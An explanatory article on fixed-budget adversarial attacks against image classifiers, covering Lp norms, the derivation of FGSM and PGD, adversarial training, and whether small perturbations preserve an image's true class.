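# Fixed-budget adversarial attacks and the assumption that small perturbations preserve the true class

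## What is a fixed-budget attack, and what does it assume about classes?

A fixed-budget adversarial attack searches for inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The attacker starts from an example with a known label, say a photograph of a cat, and searches the images that differ from it by no more than a set amount, called the budget. The attack succeeds if the model gives any of those images a label other than "cat". The budget is the same for every example.

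The idea goes back to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for the eye to notice could make neural networks mislabel images. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a quick way to compute such changes, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Researchers now use the same set of nearby images to attack models, train them to resist attack, rank them on leaderboards and prove guarantees about them. In all of this work, they keep the cat photograph's label after any change within the budget, normally without looking at the altered image to check. That is sound if every image within the budget still shows a cat, which is plainly true when the budget is small enough, but it is much less clear how small the budget has to be.

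### Images, classifiers and gradients

A computer stores a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is a vector of 784 numbers. Colour images need three numbers per pixel, and an image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, has 3,072. Each image is a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and changing the image moves it to another point.

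A classifier takes such a vector and returns a probability for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. Training also needs a single number, called the loss, that measures how badly the model did on an example. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. It is about 0.1 if that probability was 90%, and 2.3 if it was 10%.

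The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes. Ordinary training computes slopes with respect to the model's parameters and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes slopes with respect to the input instead. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if one pixel value increased slightly. If the slope is 2, raising the value by 0.01 adds about 0.02 to the loss. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, computes these slopes efficiently. FGSM uses only their signs, moving every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss.

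### Measuring a change

Saying that two images differ by "no more than" some amount requires a measure of difference. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists the three in wide use, all from the Lp family. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L0, which is called a norm but isn't strictly one, counts the pixels that changed.

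Suppose an attacker changes an image of three grey pixels from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.4, 0.5). The size of this change is 0.3 in the L∞ norm, 0.32 in L2 and 2 in L0. Brightening all three original pixels by 0.2 instead gives 0.2, 0.35 and 3, so the second change is smaller than the first in L∞ but larger in L2 and L0.

| Change to the three pixels | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.3, −0.1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.32 | 2 |
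| (+0.2, +0.2, +0.2) | 0.2 | 0.35 | 3 |

The first change is larger under L-infinity, while the second is larger under L2 and L0. The gap widens with the number of pixels, because L2 adds up small changes across the image and L-infinity depends only on the largest one. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, set the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

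None of these measures depends on what the image shows. Carlini and Wagner grant that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, give an example with a photograph of a rose hip. Random noise, motion blur and a shift in colour saturation leave it a rose hip, but a fourth change of the same L-infinity size turns it into a picture of something else. That size was 240/255, sixty times the usual budget for photographs of this kind, so the example proves nothing about the standard budgets. It does show that a norm cannot separate harmless changes from class-changing ones unless the budget is small.

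### The ball and the attack

A fixed-budget attack adds a change δ (delta) to an original input x, where the norm of δ is at most the budget ε (epsilon). The set of all inputs x + δ within this budget is called the perturbation ball of x. The ball is round under the L2 norm, but under L-infinity it is a box in which each pixel value can move up or down by up to ε, independently of the rest. A threat model states what an attacker may do, usually as a set of allowed changes.

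With 8-bit pixels and a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph can take up to 17 settings. The box around one photograph therefore contains up to 17 to the power 3,072 images, a number with about 3,780 digits. Attackers cannot try them all, so they follow the gradient.

*AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, divides them into two families. A fixed-budget attack limits the size of the change and pushes the model as far towards a wrong answer as it can within that limit, so the result for each example is a hit or a miss. A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest change δ that causes a misclassification, so the result is a distance.

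### True labels and the robust error

Scoring an attack requires a way to decide the correct label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) assume a labelling oracle, a function O that gives every possible input its true label. In practice the oracle is a group of careful people. In their experiments, Tramèr and colleagues accepted a new label only where at least 70% of the human labellers agreed on it.

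Many inputs have no true label. Static is neither a cat nor a ship, and a half-erased digit may no longer be any particular digit. Tramèr and colleagues therefore let the oracle return a "garbage class" for inputs that people cannot label, and Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier written of "rubbish class" examples. Classifiers on the standard benchmarks usually have no such option, so they must assign even static to one of the ten classes.

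Classes also include images that no camera has recorded, and attackers work with such images. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the example of a panda photograph with a little noise added. The result is not a photograph and would never turn up in the data, but a person would call it a panda, so its true label is "panda".

The standard robust error is the share of examples whose ball contains at least one input that the model does not give the original label. For a classifier f and labelled examples (x, y), the formula is

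$$\text{robust error} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left(\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\right)$$

The indicator **1** equals one when the model's answer at x + δ differs from y, and zero otherwise. The maximum over the ball is one if the model errs at any point in it. The expectation averages these maxima over the examples to give the robust error, and robust accuracy is one minus that. Because δ = 0 lies in every ball, examples that the model already gets wrong also count as errors. If a model mislabels 100 of 1,000 unperturbed test images, and an attack succeeds on 300 more, the robust error is at least 40%.

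According to Croce and colleagues, computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, so an attack gives only an upper bound, since it may miss some adversarial examples. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) says that standard evaluations report robust accuracy at a fixed budget, but argues for plotting accuracy against a growing budget instead. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses the fixed-budget definition, with the caveat that some attacks may be undiscovered.

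In evaluation, researchers draw balls around test examples, and the formula above gives the score. In adversarial training, they draw them around training examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this training its standard form, which repeatedly finds the point with the highest loss within each ball and adjusts the model to lower the loss there. The loss at x + δ is still computed with the label y. Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training to a procedure in which a model selects new points for a person to label, with the person replaced by "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". If a copied label is wrong, it makes the score inaccurate in evaluation and teaches the model a false label in training.

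### The label-preservation assumption

The y in the formula is the label of x, but the model's answer is its answer at x + δ. Muthukumar and colleagues note that robust accuracy for this reason measures the stability of a prediction and not its correctness. (Other definitions do score each altered input by its own true label; *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) calls them "exact-in-the-ball", as against the standard "constant-in-the-ball".) The two coincide under one condition:

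$$O(x+\delta) = O(x)\quad\text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

The label-preservation assumption is that no perturbation within the budget ε changes an example's true class. It has to hold for every example, and since ε is the same for all of them, whether it holds depends on the example closest to the edge of its class.

Fixed-budget attacks assume that small changes preserve the true class because checking every candidate is impractical. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* defines an adversarial example partly by its having the same true class as the original, so a panda altered into a wombat would not qualify, whatever label the model gave it. Applied literally, that definition would require a person to judge each candidate. Tramèr and colleagues observe that this reliance on an oracle for the true class made the broad definition hard to work with, and that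 researchers bounded the size of the change instead. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) likewise says that adversarial images are assumed to keep their label, and that this is usually enforced by limiting the norm of the change.

Researchers state the assumption openly. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, write that it underlies most practical approaches to robustness in computer vision. Croce and colleagues take their budgets from earlier literature, which they understand to have "chosen such that the true label should stay the same" as its criterion. Goodfellow and colleagues attached conditions at the outset, expecting x and its altered version to have the same label in problems with well-separated classes when the change was small enough that a sensor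 would discard it.

### Three claims about a ball

"Well-separated" can refer to at least three different claims about a ball, and people often mistake evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

The recorded-example claim is that no example of another class in the dataset lies inside the ball. Anyone with the data can test this by measuring distances. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) did so in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, using r-separation, which means that examples of different classes are at least 2r apart. When r equals the budget, r-separation is stronger than the recorded-example claim because it also keeps the balls of different classes from overlapping (except perhaps at their edges), but it still covers only recorded images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some dogs may look like cats, but say that such pictures mostly do not occur in clean benchmark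 datasets.

The no-other-class claim is that the ball contains no possible input of another class, recorded or not. It holds when the budget is smaller than the distance from x to the nearest input that people would put in a different class, which Tramèr and colleagues write as ε*(x). Distances between data points are not enough to establish this.

The membership claim is that every input in the ball is still a recognisable member of the original class. This is the label-preservation assumption, and it implies the no-other-class claim. If the dataset's labels are right, the no-other-class claim implies the recorded-example claim. Neither implication holds in reverse. The membership claim can fail while the no-other-class claim holds, because an attacker may ruin an image without turning it into anything else. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits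 via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found both kinds of failure among attacked CIFAR-10 images: "deceptive" images, which show an object of the wrong class, and "ambiguous" images, which show no clear object.

Scoring attacks requires the membership claim. When an attack finds a point where the model's answer is not y, the evaluator records an error, which is right only if y was the correct answer there. The no-other-class claim is not enough, because it allows the point to be an unrecognisable image with no correct answer. For example, Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square. That square lies in the ball of every MNIST digit, so under the formula, the model would have to classify it as a 3, a 7 and an 8 at once.

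A benchmark score can be accurate even if the true class changes at some points in the ball. The score depends on the label only at the points that the attack returns, and even if the label is wrong at one of those points, counting the model as failing is still correct if it also errs somewhere in the ball where the original label holds. A certificate proves that the model's answer is constant over a whole ball, so it can guarantee correct answers only if every point in the ball belongs to the original class.

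A two-dimensional example shows how one of these claims can hold while another fails. If each image has only two pixels, it is a point on a square sheet, with the first pixel's brightness running from 0 on the left to 1 on the right and the second's from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Images in the top fifth of the sheet are unrecognisable. Below that, the left half is cats and the right half is dogs, and the true boundary is a vertical line at 0.5. The dataset has cats at (0.40, 0.30) and (0.20, 0.70) and a dog at (0.75, 0.30). Each of these points has an L-infinity ball around it, which in two dimensions is a square.

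With a budget of 0.05, all three squares lie well inside their classes and every claim holds. With a budget of 0.15, the square around the first cat stretches from 0.25 to 0.55 across the sheet, and a strip of it lies in the dog region. No recorded dog is in that strip. The nearest one is 0.35 from the cat, more than twice the budget, so the data pass even the r-separation test although the no-other-class claim is false. The square around the second cat stays clear of the dog region but extends above 0.80 into the unrecognisable region, where only the membership claim fails.

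An evaluator scores two classifiers at that budget on the first cat and the dog. The first classifier's boundary matches the true one, at 0.5. When an attacker moves the cat to (0.53, 0.30), this classifier correctly labels it "dog", but the evaluator marks the label wrong. The second classifier's boundary is at 0.575, in the gap between the two squares. It labels every dog between 0.5 and 0.575 a cat, yet its robust error on the two examples is zero.

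## How does the fast gradient sign method work?

FGSM replaced a slower search that had a different aim. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a network give an image some chosen wrong label. For an image x with m pixel values and a target label l, they wanted the change r that solves

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\qquad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

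The second condition keeps every pixel value between black and white. Finding the exact answer is hard when the classifier is a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum instead, c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l). The first term grows with the size of the change, and the second is high when the network gives l a low probability. They minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that takes many gradient steps and uses past gradients to estimate how the slope is changing. They had to repeat the run with different values of the weight c to find the closest image that still fooled the network.

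The search succeeded on every network tested. Fooling two small networks on every MNIST training digit took an average distortion of about 0.06, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel. Fooling AlexNet, which classifies photographs, took 0.0065, less than two steps on the 255-step intensity scale. Larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors in the two MNIST networks.

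Goodfellow and colleagues designed FGSM to fool a network without a search. It computes one gradient and takes one step, whose size the researcher fixes in advance and measures in the L-infinity norm. The step raises the loss on the correct label without targeting a particular wrong one. Carlini and Wagner stress that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest possible change. Speed mattered most for training. Szegedy and colleagues had already improved a small network by mixing adversarial examples into its training data, but running an L-BFGS search inside the training loop took too much computation for routine use.

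The switch from a minimum-distance attack to a fixed-budget one also changed how researchers justify keeping the original labels. Readers of the 2013 results could judge from each image and its distance whether the true class had stayed the same. With FGSM, researchers choose the distance in advance, so they need some reason to believe that changes of that size preserve the true class.

### Deriving the gradient-sign step

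Let J(x) be the loss at the original image and g its gradient with respect to the pixel values. For a small change δ, the loss is close to a straight-line approximation:

$$J(x+\delta)\;\approx\;J(x)+g\cdot\delta\;=\;J(x)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The attacker cannot alter J(x), so the task is to make the dot product g·δ as large as possible while every δᵢ stays between −ε and ε. An L-infinity budget makes this easy. Since each pixel moves independently of the rest, the attacker can maximise the terms of the sum one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice for δᵢ is +ε. If gᵢ is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the pixel contributes ε|gᵢ|, and therefore

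$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} g\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

The L1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the slopes.

If an image has three pixels with slopes (2, −0.5, 0.1) and the budget is 0.1, FGSM changes the pixels by (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1), and the approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.26. The third pixel hardly affects the loss, but FGSM still moves it by the full 0.1 because the budget applies to each pixel separately.

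Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the step as a special case of Hölder's inequality. If the attacker has a budget ε in the Lp norm, the largest predicted rise is ε times the Lq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so L-infinity pairs with L1, and L2 pairs with itself. Under an L2 budget, the best step follows the gradient, not its signs. With an L2 budget of 0.173, the length of the FGSM change above, that step would be about (+0.168, −0.042, +0.008), with nearly all of the change in the first pixel.

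The slopes describe the loss close to x, and they may be quite different once the image has moved a distance of 0.25. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) found in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, for small perturbations, the straight-line term accounted for most of the damage in their experiments. Later attacks such as PGD recompute the gradient after each of many small steps to account for the changing slopes.

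### Logistic regression, where one step is exact

For some models the single step finds the worst point in the whole box. Logistic regression is the simplest classifier for two classes. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results with a constant b to get a score w·x + b, and turns the score into a probability. With labels y = 1 and y = −1, its loss is

$$\zeta\big(-y\,(w\cdot x+b)\big),\qquad \zeta(z)=\log(1+e^{z})$$

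The function ζ always increases, so the attacker wants y(w·x + b) to be as low as possible. The score is linear, which means that each pixel pushes it in the same direction at the same rate wherever the image is in the box. The best change is therefore δ = −εy sign(w), which lowers y(w·x + b) by exactly ε‖w‖₁. The worst-case loss is

$$\zeta\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y\,(w\cdot x+b)\big)$$

(The formula printed in the 2014 paper multiplies the ε‖w‖₁ term by y as well. That is right for y = 1, but for y = −1 it turns the penalty into a bonus.)

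Adversarial training of logistic regression minimises this worst-case loss, which discourages large weights. Ordinary L1 weight decay also penalises ‖w‖₁, but it adds the penalty outside the loss, so the penalty remains however well the model classifies the examples. In adversarial training, the penalty is inside ζ and fades once the model classifies an example correctly by a wide margin. In larger networks, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training with a budget of 0.25 gave good results on MNIST, while weight decay with a coefficient a hundred times smaller left a network stuck at more than 5% training error. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later extended the link to networks in general, showing that for small budgets, training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM examples amounts to adding a penalty of ε/2 times the L1 norm of the loss gradient.

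Suppose a logistic regression on MNIST has 784 inputs, every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and the budget is 0.25. A change aligned with the weights shifts the score by 784 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 3.92. If the attacker instead picks the sign of each pixel's change by tossing a coin, the contributions mostly cancel, and the shift has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √784 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.14. Both changes move every pixel by 0.25, so they have the same size in every Lp norm, but the aligned one shifts the score 28 times as far as a typical random one.

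Suppose the score started at 2, so that the model gave the correct class a probability of 88%. The random change would usually leave that probability between about 86% and 90%. The aligned change would lower the score to −1.92 and the probability to 13%.

### The results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. They tested a softmax classifier, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes, and maxout networks, which are deep networks where each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. They also tested a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, whose confidence in a class falls with distance from a stored centre.

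| Model | Data | Budget | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout network after adversarial training | MNIST | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

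The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applies to preprocessed data, not ordinary pixel values. The preprocessed data has a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so the budget is about a fifth of a standard deviation and can't be compared directly with the modern budget of 8/255.

The adversarially trained networks minimized the average of the loss on each clean example and the loss on its FGSM version. Networks trained instead on digits with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM examples, depending on the kind of noise, so exposure to noise in general does not explain the gain in robustness. Adversarial training also cut the original network's test error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger adversarially trained network averaged 0.782%, then the best published result for models that ignore the arrangement of the pixels.

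The drop from 89.4% to 17.9% measures resistance to FGSM, not to stronger attacks. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a written version of a keynote lecture, Goodfellow (2018) says that attacks using more computation could break models trained this way.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples in general by the arithmetic of the dot product. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn. The L-infinity size of the change is still ε however many inputs there are, so with enough inputs, changes too small to matter individually add up to a large change in the output. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because designers choose nearly linear components, which are easier to train. Szegedy and colleagues had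 guessed instead that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets scattered throughout the space of images, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals.

The paper's best evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets came from moving an image of a 4 along the FGSM direction. The network's class scores rose and fell in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches. Mistakes also carried over between models. When a softmax classifier and a maxout network both misread an image made to fool the maxout network, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. When an RBF network, which is much less linear, and the maxout network both misread such an image, they agreed 54.3% of the time. This pattern would be expected if the maxout network had learned something close to a linear classifier.

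Tanay and Griffin (2016) questioned this argument in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. More pixels increase the original score w·x along with the attacker's shift, they pointed out, so the ratio of the two need not change. To test this, they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling either classifier on 99% of the digits took an average change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the larger images had about fifty times as many pixels.

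They also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. In both classes the left half of the image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the noise, so an attacker can reach its decision boundary only by turning the right half grey, and then a person could not name the class either. Linearity alone is evidently not enough to make a model vulnerable. Its vulnerability also depends on whether its weights follow the features that people use.

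Simon-Gabriel and colleagues defended the idea that more inputs help the attacker, but showed that the attacker's shift grows as √n, not n, because networks with more inputs normally start training with smaller weights, which shrink in proportion to 1/√n. In the example above, going from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 pixels would halve the weights to 0.01 and raise the aligned shift from 3.92 to 7.84, while the effect of random signs would stay at 0.14. They proved square-root growth for a wide range of networks at the start of training, and found that it persisted after training unless they regularised strongly. This is compatible with the result for enlarged digits, because enlarging a digit by interpolation adds pixels that repeat their neighbours' information, and the score grows along with the attack. Extra pixels favour the attacker when the score grows more slowly than the attack.

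Researchers still disagree about the cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and a small change to some disturbs others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) combines this with the older linear theory, arguing that linearity lets an attacker use gradients and the overlaps determine which directions are sensitive. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* lists the linear theory among several competing explanations and reports no consensus. The derivation of FGSM needs only a gradient, so it doesn't depend on which theory is right. All of these theories concern the model, so they don't help determine whether an altered image keeps its true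 class.

### The argument for keeping the label

Szegedy and colleagues stated the label-preservation assumption without qualification in their introduction, writing that "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". Later in the same paper, they said only that imperceptibly small changes do not normally alter the class. This weaker claim was enough for their photographs because their search made each change as small as it could.

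Goodfellow and colleagues based their argument on the precision of sensors. An 8-bit image discards any difference in brightness smaller than 1/255 of the full range. If every pixel changes by less than the sensor can record, a classifier should not change its answer. This is why they set the conditions mentioned earlier, that the sensor would discard the change and that the argument applies to "problems with well-separated classes".

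That condition about separated classes is essential. Anyone can turn a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog in at most 255 steps, changing each pixel by no more than one grey level per step. At least one of those steps must change the true class, even if only from "cat" to "unclear". The argument from precision therefore fails for some possible images, but it can hold for images that are not already at the edge of their class, which plausibly include most photographs in a dataset.

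The argument covers changes of about one grey level, or 0.004. One of the paper's demonstrations used a change of that size to fool GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, on a photograph. Its ε was 0.007, which equals one grey level after the network rescales its input. Carlini and Wagner later made another network, Inception v3, misclassify photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. So adversarial examples exist at sizes too small to put the true label in doubt.

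The MNIST budget of 0.25 is 64 grey levels, and no sensor discards a change that large. It is also about four times the average distortion that Szegedy and colleagues needed for their small MNIST networks. The paper defends this budget separately in a footnote. According to the footnote, MNIST images contain greys but are essentially binary, with each pixel meaning roughly "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should handle perturbations in a range of width 0.5, or 0.25 in either direction. The paper adds that people can read the altered digits without difficulty.

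For a purely black-and-white digit, this argument is good, and stronger than the footnote makes it look. After any change within the budget, background pixels are at 0.25 or below and ink pixels are at 0.75 or above, so rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 restores the original digit. This works for every image in the box, including the many that FGSM would never produce. The argument is weaker for real digits because they are only "essentially" black and white. A grey pixel at the edge of a stroke, with a value of 0.4, can rise to 0.65 and round to ink, or fall to 0.15 and become even fainter. In a digit with thin or faint strokes, such pixels may determine which digit people see. People also see the grey values rather than a rounded copy, so the argument makes it likely but not certain that they will still see the original digit.

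This reasoning does not apply to photographs, where intermediate pixel values hold most of the information. For CIFAR-10, the paper gives a budget of 0.1 and a note on preprocessing, but gives no reason to think that this budget preserves the true class.

### Was the assumption unexamined?

Goodfellow and colleagues considered whether perturbed images keep their true labels. They stated a condition, defended the MNIST budget, and called copying the labels a "heuristic", acknowledging that the copied labels are guesses. They also knew that a gradient step might in principle draw a real object. In an appendix, they started from random noise and took one gradient-sign step towards the class "airplane". A CIFAR-10 network often detected an aeroplane in the result, and they printed the images so that readers could confirm that the method had not drawn real aeroplanes.

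Two years later, a slide in Goodfellow's guest lecture at Berkeley, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016), compared three perturbations of a digit, each with an L2 norm of 3.96. One changes the true class, one is random and leaves the class unchanged, and one turns the digit into rubbish. A note on the slide reads, "This is actually small. We typically use 7!" Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.25 gives an L2 norm of 7.

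This is less of a problem for the 0.25 L-infinity budget than it seems, because the budget limits the change to each pixel separately. A change of length 3.96 fits within the budget only if it alters at least 251 of the 784 pixels. Redrawing a few strokes at full strength can easily produce a change of that length, but it exceeds the budget because it changes some pixels by more than 0.25.

The 2018 keynote gives this as the main reason for preferring L-infinity. Goodfellow looked for the closest MNIST images with different labels and found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in L2. Uniform noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, which leaves a digit readable, has an L2 length of 4.8. An L2 ball big enough to include the harmless noise would therefore also include a digit of another class. In L-infinity, the noise measures 0.3, which is less than the 0.76 between the closest pair of different digits. This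 is evidence only for the recorded-example claim, and Goodfellow left out all the 1s because many of them look like 7s, although those pairs would be the most useful to measure. Tanay and Griffin had called the choice of L-infinity "reasonable but arbitrary", noting that it gives a change to one corner pixel the same size as the same change to the whole image.

On MNIST, the assumption that small perturbations preserve the true class was examined but not really tested. The footnote reports that people could read the altered digits, but it gives no number of readers or error rate. Those digits were also unsuitable for testing the assumption, because FGSM picks the point in the box that does the most harm to a model, and a digit that fools a network may be perfectly clear to a person. Testing the assumption requires searching the same box for the image most likely to change a person's answer,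 as later researchers did.

Tanay and Griffin raised a doubt about the FGSM images themselves. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM at 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. They said the perturbation had no recognisable connection with the difference between a 3 and a 7, but Tanay and Griffin showed that the classifier's weights look like the average 3 minus the average 7. If so, an attack on a 3 makes it slightly more like a 7, and part of the classifier's error is a response to real evidence for the other class. A person may well still read the image as a 3, but the perturbation is not meaningless noise, though FGSM perturbations of photographs look that way.

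The reason for choosing a particular budget also changed. In 2014 the perturbation was supposed to be small enough for a sensor to discard. Carlini and Wagner, describing FGSM in 2016, say that ε should be too small to detect, although a perturbation of 0.25 on a handwritten digit is clearly detectable. In a 2018 keynote, Goodfellow called it a misconception that perturbations were meant to be imperceptible. He wanted ε to be as large as possible while still preserving classes, to test a model on as much of the input space as possible. That goal pushes the budget towards the edge of the nearest class. The sensor argument can't justify a budget that large, and setting it even slightly too high puts inputs with wrong labels inside the ball. Goodfellow also called the norm-ball setting a "toy game" for basic research and asked for better ways to label new points.

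In 2014, the assumption that small perturbations preserve the true class was more or less unexamined for CIFAR-10, at least in print. Newer textbooks have inherited a definition that also leaves it unexamined. Zhao's monograph warns that a norm ball does not fully capture what looks similar to people, but it still defines an adversarial example as any point in the ball that the classifier does not label y, with no condition on what the altered image shows.

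## Which attacks replaced the single gradient-sign step?

FGSM's single step is the best possible move only if the loss gradient at the original image stays the same across the whole range of allowed perturbations. Within two years, researchers had begun replacing that step with many shorter ones, which uncovered errors that FGSM missed at the same budget.

### How one step misses

Suppose the budget is 0.1, the model chooses between two classes, and raising one pixel by t changes the loss on the correct label to

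$$J(t)=0.6+8t-100t^2,\qquad 0\le t\le 0.1$$

while lowering the pixel only reduces the loss. The slope at the start is 8, so the straight-line approximation predicts that a full step of 0.1 will raise the loss from 0.6 to 1.4. In fact the loss peaks at 0.76, when t is 0.04, and then falls to 0.4 at the edge of the ball. FGSM goes to the edge and ends up with a lower loss than it started with. A two-class model makes a mistake when the loss exceeds 0.69, so this ball does contain an error, and FGSM has stepped over it.

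An attacker who takes steps of 0.01 and recomputes the slope each time finds slopes of 8, 6, 4, 2 and finally 0, and stops at the peak. With thousands of pixels, the gradient can change direction as well as steepness, so a pixel that FGSM brightens may need darkening halfway along. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) state in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM's single step is sure to find the worst point in the ball if the gradient is constant throughout it.

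### Many short steps

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the "basic iterative method", which repeats FGSM with a small step. Each step changed every pixel value by 1 on the 0–255 scale, and the method then clipped any value that differed from the original by more than ε. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For ε = 8 this gives ten steps, enough for a pixel to reach the ε limit.

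Kurakin and colleagues compared the attacks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs spanning 1,000 classes. FGSM halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 network even at the smallest budgets, but larger budgets reduced it little further until ε passed 32 grey levels. Accuracy then fell to almost zero at 128, mainly because that much noise made the photographs unrecognisable even to people. The iterative attacks fooled the network more often and left the content of the photographs intact. They kept ε at 16 or below in their remaining experiments, since people see a change of that size as slight noise, if they see it at all.

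They also addressed a problem specific to ImageNet, where an attack that only raises the loss may change the predicted label from one breed of sled dog to another. Their "least likely class" version pushes the prediction towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, so a successful attack might make the model label a dog as an aeroplane.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard in 2017, adds a random start. Its update is

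$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^{t}))\big)$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns a point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity ball, projecting just means clipping each pixel separately. If the budget is 8 grey levels and a pixel has already risen by 7, a step of 2 takes it to 9, and the projection puts it back to 8. The attacker also keeps every value between black and white.

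The attack starts at a random point in the ball because the loss may have several local maxima, and a run from the original image reaches only one of them. An evaluator can restart from many random points and count the attack as successful if any run fools the model. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and with 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3 on MNIST.

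### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues treated attack and defence as two halves of one optimisation problem. With θ for the model's parameters, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} J(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

For each batch of examples, the researcher runs PGD to approximate the inner maximisation, then takes one training step on the outer minimisation, using the gradient with respect to θ at the attacked images. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem guarantees that a small enough step against this gradient lowers the worst-case loss, provided the attack has found the true maximum. Neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the loss on attacked examples fell steadily.

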